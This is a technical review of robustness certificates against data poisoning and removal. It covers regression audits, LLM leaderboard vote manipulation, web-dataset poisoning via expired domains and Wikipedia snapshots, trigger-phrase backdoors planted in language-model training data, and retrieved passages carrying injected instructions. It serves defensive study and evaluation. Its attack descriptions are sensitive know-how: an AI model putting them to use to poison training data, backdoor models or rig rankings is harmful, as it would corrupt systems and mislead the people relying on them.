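Trying every set of four records from a dataset of 400 would take over a billion refits, or 33 years at one per second. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, avoid this by computing every record's influence from a single fit. They sort the records by influence, select those that most support the conclusion, and add up their influences to predict the effect of dropping them. They then refit without those records to see whether the conclusion changes. The procedure can test for a change of sign, a loss of significance, or a significant result in the opposite direction.

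One audited regression comes from a microcredit trial in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The estimated effect on business profit was −4.55 dollars per two weeks, with a standard error of 5.88. Removing a single household changes the estimate to +0.40 and lowers the standard error to 3.19, so that household accounted for about 70% of the estimate's variance. The original estimate was not significant, so its sign was already uncertain, but removing 15 households produces a significant gain of 7.03, with a standard error of 2.55.

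The second example had much stronger evidence. In 2008, Oregon held a lottery for places in Medicaid, a public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. A 2012 study of the lottery found that insurance improved all seven self-reported health outcomes that Broderick and colleagues re-examined, most with p-values well below 0.01. Each analysis has between 21,000 and 24,000 respondents.

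| Change in the estimated effect of insurance | Respondents removed, across the seven outcomes | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| No longer significant | 10 to 162 | 0.05% to 0.69% |
| Negative | 73 to 275 | 0.33% to 1.18% |
| Significantly negative | 144 to 381 | 0.66% to 1.63% |

Refitting confirmed 19 of these 21 changes. In the other two, the estimate became negative but fell just short of significance.

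Discarding outliers beforehand does not necessarily make a result robust. The Mexican programme Progresa gave cash to poor households, and a 2009 study estimated its effect on them and on their ineligible neighbours. The study excluded the neighbours with the highest consumption, but its results for neighbours are still much more fragile than those for poor households.

### Why large samples can still be fragile

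A result can be many standard errors from zero and still depend on 1% of the data. The standard error is σ/√N, where N is the number of records and σ measures how noisy the estimate is. Broderick and colleagues show that, as long as the first-order approximation holds, dropping the worst 1% of records moves the estimate by about 0.027σ if the influences are normally distributed, and by at most 0.1σ whatever their distribution. In the normal case, the shift is 0.027√N standard errors, or 2.7 for 10,000 records and 27 for a million. Dropping the worst 10,000 records from a sample of a million would therefore reverse the sign of an estimate ten standard errors from zero.

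This kind of fragility arises whenever the effect is small compared with σ, even if the data are sound and the model is correct. Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove it. Broderick and colleagues suggest treating fragile results as less likely to apply to a slightly different population, rather than discarding them.

An adversary is usually limited to a fixed number of records rather than a share of the dataset, and a larger sample gives more protection against a fixed number. The percentages in these audits can therefore make a large dataset look more vulnerable than it is.

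### What a failed search leaves open

If removing a set of records and refitting changes the conclusion, that set is a counterexample. As with other attack searches, failing to find such a set does not certify that none exists. Influential records can mask one another, so that removing any one of them has little effect because the others keep the estimate close to its original value.

Suppose we fit a regression line through the origin to 100 records. The squared explanatory values of 98 ordinary records sum to 2, and those records alone give a slope of −1. The other two records both have explanatory value 7 and outcome 7. The slope for all 100 records is (98 − 2)/(98 + 2), or 0.96. The influence function predicts that removing the two unusual records would lower the slope to 0.92, but it actually falls to −1. An analyst who refits only when the approximation predicts a change of sign would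 miss this reversal.

Broderick and colleagues prove a bound on the error of their approximation for any given dataset, which could in principle turn a failed search into a certificate. However, they do not expect its constants to be useful in practice.

### Certifying regressions with few variables

*Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions* (Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) presents algorithms that can certify that removing records within a given budget will not flip the sign of a regression coefficient. The algorithms allow for removing fractions of a record. Removing whole records is a special case, so if no fractional removal within the budget brings the coefficient to zero, no removal of whole records does either.

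If the coefficient of interest is set to zero and the others are fixed, the conditions for a least-squares solution are linear in the records' weights, so a linear programme finds the smallest removal that satisfies them. But the other coefficients could take any values. Trying a grid of values finds removals that make the coefficient zero, which gives only an upper limit on the number needed. A certificate must also cover the values between the grid points, so the certifying algorithm divides the whole space into regions and bounds the removal needed in each.

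The number of regions grows quickly with the number of variables. Moitra and Rohatgi's exact algorithm takes n^(O(d³)) time for n records and d variables. They also prove that the exponent of any exact algorithm must grow at least in proportion to d, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that a standard logic problem takes exponential time to solve. With 1,000 records and ten variables, n^d is 10³⁰.

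The hardness result does not rule out faster approximate algorithms. One of the paper's algorithms runs in about n^d time and estimates the number of removals to within a small fraction of n, provided that no candidate line or plane passes almost exactly through many records. Another requires a stronger condition of the same type, and its running time is exponential in d but only polynomial in n.

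Moitra and Rohatgi also implemented versions whose bounds hold without any such condition, and tested them on the Boston Housing data, using each pair of features to predict house values. For most pairs, the upper and lower bounds were within a factor of two. They certified some signs against removing as much as half the data, and found that others were fragile even though a greedy search had suggested they were stable.

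### Bounding every removal set at once

Published regressions often have dozens or hundreds of variables. Freund and Hopkins proposed a faster certifier in 2023, but *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2024) reports that it needs strong assumptions and too many records to give reasonable bounds in practice. On a simulated dataset with 4,000 records and 50 variables, the 2023 certifier gave a trivial bound, while Rubinstein and Hopkins's algorithm gave one that nearly matched the best attack.

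Their method starts from an exact formula. They first rescale the variables so that X′X, the matrix of summed products, is the identity matrix I. Let xᵢ be a record's vector of explanatory variables and rᵢ its residual. Removing a set T of records then lowers the vector of coefficients by

(I − M)⁻¹ Σ rᵢxᵢ,

where the sum is over T, and M is the sum of xᵢxᵢ′ over T. Without the inverse, this would be the influence function's prediction, and the worst k removals would simply be the k records with the largest influences. The inverse adds a remainder, which is due to leverage and to interactions between the removed records. For the coefficient of interest, the remainder is at most

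[1/(1 − λ)] × |Me| × |Σ rᵢxᵢ|,

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of M and must be below 1, e is the unit vector that picks out the coefficient, and the bars denote a vector's length.

The same calculation gives an upper limit on each factor by bounding the length of a sum of k vectors, one for each removed record. The squared length of this sum is the total of the inner products of each vector in the set with every vector in the set, including itself. For each record in the dataset, the algorithm adds up its k largest inner products with any records, then adds up the k largest of these totals. The squared length for any set of k records is at most this result, so the bound covers every removal set without listing them.

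The bound is loose because the worst set may differ between factors, but this matters little when the remainder is small. In a regression with one variable and 100 records, each with x equal to 0.1 or −0.1, M is 0.05 for any five removals, so the remainder is at most 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%, of the largest possible first-order effect. Kim's certificate, by contrast, uses worst-case constants for the whole effect of refitting. For well-behaved data, Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that the ratio of their upper and lower bounds exceeds 1 by about (d + k√d)/n, up to logarithmic factors.

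Real regressions often include a yes/no variable for each category, such as each country. Removing every record from one country leaves no data to estimate that country's coefficient, so λ reaches 1 and the bound becomes infinite. A second algorithm, OHARE, first subtracts category averages from the outcome and the other variables, which leaves the coefficient of interest unchanged. It then uses dynamic programming to find the worst way to divide k removals among the categories.

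Rubinstein and Hopkins ran OHARE on 14 published regressions. In the table, the proven minimum is a lower bound on the number of removals needed to change the sign, so the certified budget is one less. The attacks come from a greedy search by Kuschnig and colleagues that recomputes the influences after each removal. The first regression has 209 variables and comes from a study of whether democracies report economic growth more accurately than dictatorships.

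| Regression | Records | Proven minimum | Smallest attack found | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth reporting | 3,895 | 29 | 110 | 3.8 |
| Progresa, neighbours, period 8 | 4,543 | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Progresa, neighbours, period 9 | 3,769 | 17 | 21 | 1.2 |
| Progresa, neighbours, period 10 | 4,191 | 20 | 26 | 1.3 |
| Progresa, poor households, period 8 | 10,781 | 119 | 224 | 1.9 |
| Progresa, poor households, period 9 | 9,489 | 126 | 314 | 2.5 |
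| Progresa, poor households, period 10 | 10,368 | 178 | 555 | 3.1 |
| Medicaid, good health | 23,361 | 77 | 257 | 3.3 |
| Medicaid, health not poor | 23,361 | 40 | 149 | 3.7 |
| Medicaid, health stable or improving | 23,407 | 52 | 184 | 3.5 |
| Medicaid, days of normal activity | 21,881 | 21 | 72 | 3.4 |
| Medicaid, days of good physical health | 21,384 | 25 | 84 | 3.4 |
| Medicaid, days of good mental health | 21,601 | 31 | 118 | 3.8 |
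| Medicaid, not depressed | 23,147 | 32 | 116 | 3.6 |

For Progresa's neighbours in period 8, the bounds are equal, so exactly five removals are needed. For growth reporting, removing 28 records cannot change the sign and removing 110 can, which leaves budgets of 29 to 109 undecided. The figures do not show how much of each gap comes from a loose bound and how much from a weak attack. Every run took less than ten minutes on one processor core, but the larger ones needed up to 52 gigabytes of memory.

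These certificates cover only the sign, and an estimate usually loses significance before its sign changes. For days of normal activity in the Medicaid data, removing any 20 respondents leaves the sign unchanged, but removing ten can make the result non-significant.

### Records planted earlier and records added later

As with the exam scores, a removal certificate also covers records that were already inserted. If at most 28 of the growth-reporting records were planted, the genuine records give the same sign as the full dataset, but 110 planted records could have determined the sign.

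The guarantee also assumes that the planted records did not influence earlier steps of the analysis. The Progresa study excluded neighbours whose consumption was above 10,000, a fixed limit that planted records cannot change.

A certificate that covers many removals still guarantees nothing about additions. Suppose 100 records have explanatory values of 1 or −1, and every outcome equals the explanatory value. The slope is 1, and it stays 1 whichever 99 records an analyst removes. But adding one record with explanatory value 10 and outcome −11 changes the slope to (100 − 110)/(100 + 100), or −0.05. If explanatory values and outcomes must both lie between −1 and 1, an adversary needs to add 101 records to make the slope negative.

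The same algebra could certify a regression against insertions from a finite catalog. Adding a set of records changes the coefficients by (I + M)⁻¹ Σ rᵢxᵢ, where the sums are now over the added records and rᵢ is an added record's residual from the current fit. A factor of at most 1 replaces 1/(1 − λ), so the bound is always finite, unlike the bound for removals. Rubinstein and Hopkins leave changes other than removal to future research.

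### Rankings built from votes

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, shows visitors answers from two unnamed language models and asks which is better. It turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a score θ and assumes that model i beats model j with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))). A gap of 0.4 between two scores means the stronger model wins about 60% of the time. A tie counts as half a win for each. The fitted scores are those that make the observed votes most probable. This is a logistic regression with one coefficient per model, so influence functions apply directly. Each score depends on the opponents' scores, so a vote between two models can affect the rank of a third.

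Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, applied Broderick and colleagues' method to these scores. In a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, dropping two changed which of two GPT-4 versions came first. In both votes, one of these versions had lost to a far lower-ranked model. When the researchers used GPT-5.1 to compare the answers, its judgments differed from the voters' both times, so the votes may have been careless.

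The ranking is fragile mainly because the leading models have almost equal scores. When Huang and colleagues excluded every vote involving the second-placed model, changing the leader took the removal of 38 other votes. When they excluded the models in second to fifth place, it took 63, still only 0.1% of the votes. Dropping 17 of 109,892 basketball games also changes the top team.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the search to flipped and added votes. They used influence functions to choose the votes, then refitted the scores. For each search, the table gives the smallest number of changes found that altered first place. MT-Bench uses expert judges and carefully chosen questions.

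| Dataset | Votes or games | Dropped (Huang and colleagues) | Dropped (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) | Flipped | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 21 |
| Vision Arena | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 | none found |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 | none found |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 | none found |
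| Basketball (NBA) | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 | 55 |
| Tennis (ATP) | 278 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 9 |

Oyarhoseini and colleagues call a dataset "robust" if their search finds no successful change within 5% of the votes, but a failed search does not certify that no such change exists. On WebDev Arena, which compares models at building web pages, their search needed 179 removals, although the earlier search had needed only 18. Their finding that added votes cannot change the WebDev Arena leader is also doubtful. To first order, flipping a vote narrows the gap between two models most when the vote is from a direct match between them. Adding a win for the runner-up over a leader with nearly the same score should have at least a quarter of that effect, even if existing votes count twice as much as added ones. Since 12 flips changed the leader, a few dozen added votes should too, far fewer than the 525 that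 the search allowed.

### How far added votes can move a model

Promoting a particular model is harder than changing whichever top position is closest to a tie. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) studied promotion on about 100,000 LMArena votes covering 55 models. The adversary votes on randomly chosen pairs, and only 3.6% of these include the model to be promoted. Votes on the other pairs still help, because a vote for a weak model against a close rival lowers the rival's score.

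Gaining two or three places typically took fewer than 2,000 added votes, or 2%. With up to 10,000, the best attack raised a model by 20 places, and 23 of the 55 models rose by more than ten. This attack chose each vote by recalculating the scores. A much simpler attack always votes for the promoted model if it appears and otherwise for the weaker of the two models shown. The simpler attack brought 15 models into the top five and the first attack brought eight, so the first had missed better attacks on some models.

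These figures are much larger than the nine added votes that changed first place on Chatbot Arena. In that case, the adversary could choose both the pair and the winner, and the top two models were nearly tied. Random pairs are a more realistic assumption for a live leaderboard. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Min and colleagues in which adding a few hundred votes to about 1.7 million significantly changed the top ranks.

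An adversary can promote a model using only honest votes. Fleisig and colleagues also added up to 10,000 copies of real votes from the language in which the promoted model did best. Someone could produce such votes by writing every prompt in that language and always choosing the better answer. The bias comes from selecting which votes to add, as with an adversary who adds only correct records. Another attack adds copies of an existing model that usually loses to the promoted model but beats the promoted model's rivals. Ten copies moved one model from 19th place to fourth, although most gains were between one and seven places. Combining the three attacks raised a model by up to 45 places.

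### Certificates and defences for rankings

No certificate for Bradley–Terry rankings appears to exist. Rubinstein and Hopkins name logistic regression as an important next step, and a Bradley–Terry fit is a logistic regression. An operator could instead obtain a certificate by changing the ranking procedure, for example by using Deep Partition Aggregation and fitting a separate ranking to each part of the data.

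The known attacks on the 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes mean that no method can certify first place against more than one removal or eight additions. Because the top two models are so close, the parts would also split almost evenly between them. A certificate would be more useful for a claim with a wider margin, such as that a model is among the top ten.

Operators have so far concentrated on keeping harmful votes out. Several of Chatbot Arena's creators co-wrote a 2025 study that, according to Huang and colleagues, showed how attackers can identify the unnamed models. The study recommended authentication, rate limits and malicious-vote detection. LMArena also filters out answers in which a model gives its own name, but Fleisig and colleagues could still recognise models from their writing. They identified open-weight models with over 80% precision by checking which model gave the answer the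 highest probability. For proprietary models, they compared the answer with a newly generated one and achieved 40–50% precision.

Singh and colleagues argued in 2025 that private testing before release and uneven sampling on LMArena favoured some companies. LMArena has publicly answered this criticism, and how serious the problems are is still disputed. The exchange was about how LMArena runs the leaderboard, not about votes added by outsiders.

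Authentication and rate limits reduce the number of votes an adversary can cast but do not change how many votes a ranking can withstand. They can make a 2,000-vote attack difficult but offer little protection when nine votes are enough. Detecting malicious votes is also unlikely to stop someone who votes honestly on carefully chosen prompts.

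## Certificates in deployed data and machine-learning pipelines

A certificate protects a live system only if it covers at least as many added records as an adversary could get accepted. In some web datasets, an adversary could cheaply plant tens of thousands of records, far more than published certificates cover. Certificates now also exist for text generation, retrieval systems and online learning, but each covers only one route by which bad data can arrive.

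### The price of poisoning web data

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. When a domain's registration lapses, anyone can buy it and serve different images from the same addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 of its 408 million captioned images, and that $1,000 would have bought control of at least 200,000.

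To find out whether people still downloaded such datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests, without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already carried out this attack, and found none.

A successful attack takes far fewer images. The researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025%, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on the result. The attack gave a chosen image the intended wrong label 60% of the time.

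This adversary replaces images but cannot add addresses or change captions, so a certificate against insertion does not apply. A vote among models trained on separate parts of the data can certify a decision against replacement. If a hash of the web address determines the part, each replaced image affects only one model. Certifying a decision against 41,000 replaced images would still take at least 82,000 parts, even if all the models agreed, and each part would have only about 5,000 images. The analyst could instead send all the images from one domain to the same part. The budget would then count domains, which the adversary has to buy. With 100 parts, a unanimous decision could be certified against the replacement of images from almost 50 domains.

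Wikipedia is vulnerable because training datasets use snapshots of the whole site, which Wikipedia takes twice a month in a predictable order. Editors revert vandalism within minutes on average, but an adversary who edits a page just before it is copied gets the edit into the snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues suggest taking the snapshot in random order, or delaying new edits until moderators have had time to revert them.

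For image datasets, "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" recommends publishing a cryptographic hash of each image so that users can detect replacements. Six of the ten datasets it studied have done so. But the check also rejects harmless changes such as resizing. By August 2022, 183 million LAION-400M images had changed noticeably, and a strict check would have discarded them, about 45% of the dataset, although the researchers found nothing malicious on the domains they inspected.

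### Why a percentage can mislead

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many poisoned documents it takes to put a backdoor into a language model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half trained on about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter, and the rest on about 10 or 40. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which consisted of some ordinary text followed by the trigger phrase and random tokens.

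With 250 documents, the attack worked on every model, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. With 20 training tokens per parameter, the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

Earlier research had assumed that the adversary controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that would be about 155,000 documents of the same average length. But the number of documents needed barely changes as datasets grow, and a larger dataset offers more places to plant them. Thinking in percentages would therefore wrongly suggest that poisoning gets harder with scale. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that the snapshot attack could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. This would be 0.27% of Dolma, a typical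 training dataset, or more than a thousand times the share that was enough to poison the largest model.

Certificates stated as percentages have the same problem. A certificate for 0.01% of the records covers 250 records in a dataset of 2.5 million, but only five in a dataset of 50,000.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

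The 250 documents are only an upper limit on the critical budget, because fewer might succeed if they were better designed. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, though, and more complex ones may take more documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive the safety training that developers apply before release. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language.

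Certifying a model against 250 added documents by voting would require splitting the training data into at least 500 parts and training a separate model on each. For the largest model, trained on 260 billion tokens, each part would have at most 520 million tokens, enough for only 26 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. The certified system would therefore lose most of the original model's capability.

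### Certificates for generated text

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, so voting is more practical there. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, fine-tune copies of one language model on separate parts of a dataset and have them vote on each token. A changed token can alter everything after it, so the certificate for the fifth token holds only if the first four are unchanged, and the certificate for a whole phrase is limited by its least secure token.

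Ghitu and Wicker distinguish two guarantees. Stability means the adversary cannot change the output at all, while validity means it cannot produce a particular harmful output. Suppose 20 models choose a tool for an office assistant. Nine vote to send a reminder, eight to draft an email and three to search a calendar. One changed vote can make drafting an email win, so the output has no stability certificate. But to make the assistant transfer money, which has no votes, the adversary has to change seven votes, assuming it loses ties. Seven votes for the transfer are enough if the reminder and the email each drop to six. Six votes would be enough only if both dropped to five, which takes seven changes. The decision not to transfer money is therefore certified against six changed records.

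In their largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of tool use among 500 copies of a model with one billion parameters. For the median test case, an adversary would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5%, to make the system call a different valid tool. The maximum possible with 500 models is about 250, so the models were almost unanimous. The system chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% without fine-tuning. Running all 500 models in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per query, compared with 0.3 for a single model. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made this about six times faster but lowered the median to 163 examples and accuracy to 54%.

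The 500 models share the same pretrained base, and the certificate does not cover the data used to train that base. Documents like those in Souly and colleagues' experiment could therefore affect every vote. The certificate's coverage also depends on how the data was divided. Each part had exactly 100 examples, whereas a hash function would normally produce parts of unequal size. If Ghitu and Wicker divided the examples by position, the certificate covers replaced examples but not inserted ones.

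They also certified models trained on human preferences between answers, this time with 20 parts. The next table gives the share of prompts for which the first token was certified not to change, and the average number of tokens of a known harmful answer that the certificate rules out.

| Model | First token, 1 change | First token, 9 changes | First token, 9 changes, with run-off | Harmful answer, 1 change | Harmful answer, 9 changes |
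|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 94.6% | 45.5% | 62.0% | 20.8 tokens | 9.2 tokens |
| Gemma2-2B | 86.3% | 9.6% | 42.4% | 20.5 tokens | 8.2 tokens |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 91.8% | 22.5% | 53.9% | 25.4 tokens | 8.6 tokens |

Considering 100 prompts together raised the values in the last column to more than 21 tokens for every model. But that calculation bounds how many of the 100 prompts a single poisoned dataset can affect, so it does not certify any particular prompt.

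An existing attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against a single model, but at most 5.7% of the time against the vote of 20 models. This may be because each of the 20 models saw the same share of poisoned examples but only a twentieth as many, and the number matters more than the share. The attack was also designed for single models, so an adversary who expects a vote might do better. The attack is far too large for the certificate to cover. Ghitu and Wicker exclude backdoors that use a trigger and attacks through the prompt.

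### Systems that answer from retrieved documents

Many chatbots and search engines retrieve documents relevant to a question and give them to a language model with the question. An adversary can change the answer by planting documents, without altering any training data. *TRIS* (2026) reports that an attack called PoisonedRAG succeeds more than 90% of the time with five planted documents per question.

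*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each retrieved passage separately. RobustRAG then counts how many answers contain each keyword and gives the model only the frequent keywords to write a final answer.

Suppose a system is asked which mountain is the highest and retrieves ten passages, one of them malicious. It answers the question from each passage separately and keeps the keywords that appear in at least two answers. Of the nine answers from genuine passages, six contain "Everest" and one contains "Sagarmatha", its Nepali name. The malicious passage can add at most one to any keyword's count, so "Everest" stays regardless, and "Fuji", which appears in no genuine answer, cannot reach two. The adversary can decide only whether "Sagarmatha" stays. The analyst therefore generates the final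 answer with and without that keyword, and certifies the question if both answers are correct.

Xiang and colleagues tested this on 100 questions about recent news with the model Mistral-7B and one malicious passage out of ten.

| | Ordinary retrieval | RobustRAG with keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 69% | 71% |
| Accuracy when the passage contains instructions to the model | 5% | 72% |
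| Accuracy when the passage contains a false claim | 16% | 72% |
| Certified accuracy | none | 38% |

For about a third of the questions, neither attack prevented a correct answer, but there was no certificate either. The gap was much smaller for multiple-choice questions, where the system only counts votes. Accuracy was 81%, and 71% of the questions were certified. Much of the gap therefore comes from combining free text. For some of the longer biographies, the researchers checked only a random 100 of the possible responses, so those figures are estimates rather than certificates.

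The budget counts malicious passages among the ten retrieved, not documents planted in the database, so the certificate relies on the search engine to keep most planted documents out of those ten. Certified accuracy falls to zero when five of the ten passages are malicious, the number PoisonedRAG uses.

The certification procedure also requires clean passages and the correct answer, so it can measure robustness on test questions but cannot certify answers for live users. For a multiple-choice question, an operator could instead check the observed votes. If the leading answer is more than two votes ahead, one malicious passage cannot have decided the result.

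*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model to check which documents give contradictory answers. It keeps the largest set of documents whose answers are all compatible, breaking ties in favor of documents the search engine ranks higher. If the second model makes no mistakes and fewer than half the documents are malicious, this set contains exactly the genuine ones.

With an imperfect second model, the guarantee is weaker. It holds only with high probability, and only if at most a fifth of the documents are malicious and the number of documents is large enough. It also requires that the second model rarely report a contradiction between two genuine answers. This rate must be below about 6% with eight genuine documents and below 0.6% with 80. The model Shen and colleagues chose is wrong about 9% of the time on a standard test and 30% of the time on a deliberately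 difficult one. Not all these errors are false contradictions, but the condition may well fail in practice. An adversary can also write text to fool the second model, so an error rate measured on test data is not a proven limit.

*PRA-RAG* (2026) proves an upper bound on how far poisoned documents can shift the meaning of the retrieved material, measured as a numerical distance. It does this without generating many separate answers. To certify an answer, an operator would also have to know how large a shift would change it.

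### Adversaries who react while a model learns

If a model learns continuously from user feedback, an adversary can watch it change before choosing the next record. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, derive a certificate for this situation. At each step, the learner receives with a fixed probability a poisoned record, which the adversary chooses from an allowed set. The certificate is an upper bound on the long-run average damage.

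Suppose an estimate starts at 0.60 and moves a tenth of the way towards each new exam score. Genuine scores are all 0.60, and 5% of scores come from an adversary who wants to lower the estimate and may choose anything from 0 to 1. Let the damage d be how far the estimate is below 0.60. The proof tracks a quantity called a potential, here 10d. A genuine score lowers the potential by d, and a zero, the adversary's most damaging choice, changes it by 0.6 − d, so the expected change is at most 0.03 − d. The damage plus the expected change in the potential is therefore at most 0.03 at every step. Over many steps, the changes in the potential nearly cancel, so the average damage is at most 0.03 whatever strategy the adversary uses.

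The average estimate is thus at least 0.57, which would be above a pass mark of 0.50. But two zeros in a row lower an estimate of 0.60 to 0.486, and two poisoned scores arrive in a row about once every 400 steps. The certificate does not cover a decision that depends on the estimate at a single moment, or an adversary who opens many accounts in one night and so raises the share of poisoned records above 5%.

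The general method applies to any online learner, but Bose and colleagues could compute useful bounds only for mean estimation and linear classifiers. They use the bounds to choose how much noise or regularisation to add as a defence. ServiceNow's *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning* reports that a defence tuned on ten Gaussian distributions made mean estimates much more accurate under attack across a set of 50. ServiceNow, which employs one of the researchers, suggests that the method could also protect models trained on human feedback, but this would require bounds for much more complex learners.

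### False reports in a fairness audit

Adversaries can also poison the data used to check a model. Several organisations may audit a model together by pooling counts, because none has enough representative test cases. Suppose 25 auditors each test a toxicity filter on 100 comments. The filter flags 200 of 2,000 comments about group A, or 10%, and 165 of 500 about group B, or 33%. The auditors call the filter fair if the two rates differ by at most five percentage points, so it fails. If two false auditors then each claim to have tested 300 comments about group B without a single flag, group B's rate falls to 165/1,100, or 15%, and the filter passes.

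Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, found the same problem with a real language model that classified comments about Christians and Muslims. The true difference between the two groups was 23 points, but the model passed as fair when two false auditors, each submitting a report as large as the largest honest one, joined 20 honest auditors. The false reports looked plausible because honest auditors may also have unusual sets of comments.

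Limiting the size of each report makes a certificate possible. If each auditor in the example may report at most 100 comments, false auditors reduce the difference most by claiming some flagged comments about group A and some unflagged ones about group B. Four of them can reduce it only to 5.3 points, while five can bring it below 5, so the verdict is certified against up to four false auditors, but not five.

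Biswas and colleagues also limit the number of queries per auditor and spread the audit over many rounds. Without a further defence, a single false auditor who adapted to the others' reports made the model appear fair after about 80% of the rounds, and three such auditors did so after about 10%. Their defence gives less weight to auditors whose new results differ from their own earlier ones. With this defence, very and moderately unfair models never passed as fair, even when 49% of the auditors were false. Models close to the fairness limit remained the hardest to protect.

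These results cover only an attacker that changes its claims from round to round. An adversary could repeat the same false rates in every round. With 300 queries per round split evenly between the groups, the published formula would give such an auditor's tenth report a weight of about 0.65. A typical honest report gets about 0.2, because honest samples vary by chance. The defence may therefore favour a consistent liar. It also assumes that someone has approved every auditor's identity and that false auditors do not coordinate.

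### Using a certificate in a pipeline

An operator should set the threat model before computing any certificates, because otherwise they might choose whichever budget the system happens to withstand. The budget also needs rules that enforce it. Suppose a company accepts at most ten feedback records per account and believes that an adversary could control at most three accounts. The budget is then 30 records. The company needs the per-account limit to justify any budget, and it needs identity checks to justify assuming three accounts. Kim's simulations suggest that source limits may reduce the worst-case movement less than expected after refitting, so the operator should recompute the certificate with the limits in place.

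Duplicate checks stop an adversary from submitting one harmful record many times, although reworded copies may get through. The certificate also has to cover the duplicate check, since it is part of the pipeline. If the check deletes both copies of a duplicated record, an adversary can remove a genuine record by submitting a copy of it, and a certificate against insertion no longer applies. Keeping the earliest copy avoids this.

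The operator should also decide in advance what to do with each type of result.

| Result | What the operator knows | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | No feasible attack within the budget changes the decision | Act on the decision, and record the threat model with it |
| Attackable | A specific set of records would change the decision | Do not automate the decision; tighten the limits or change the procedure, then test again |
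| Undecided | Neither a proof nor an attack exists yet | Send the case to a person or use a safe default; try a tighter bound and a stronger attack if the stakes justify it |

If a decision is attackable, the operator can also use the successful attack to look for similar records already in the data. For undecided cases, the right default depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Ghitu and Wicker suggest warning users about insecure details in a proposed bank transfer so they can check those details before approving it. A film recommendation needs no such check. The number of undecided cases matters too, because a system that certifies only 38% of its answers would leave too many for a review team to check.

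Operators have to recompute a certificate whenever the data change. In the exam with 100 scores and a mean of 0.60, the certificate guarantees a pass against 20 additions. If an adversary adds ten zeros in the first month, the mean falls to 0.545 and the new certificate covers only ten more. After ten more zeros in the second month, the mean is exactly 0.50 and the certificate covers none. An operator who still relied on the first certificate would wrongly expect the pass to survive another 20 additions. An operator who checked each month only whether the next ten additions were safe would get a warning only after the second batch, when one more zero is enough for a fail. It is therefore better to count all untrusted additions since the last dataset the operator had reason to trust.

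### Official guidance

Two prominent official documents on poisoning do not call for certificates. The 2025 update of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of adversarial machine learning classifies poisoning attacks and describes possible defences, but it is voluntary and sets no minimum poisoning budget. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to exploit their vulnerabilities, including, where appropriate, through measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. A developer could offer a certificate as evidence of such a measure, but the article leaves the choice of technique open, so filters, integrity checks or monitoring might also be enough.
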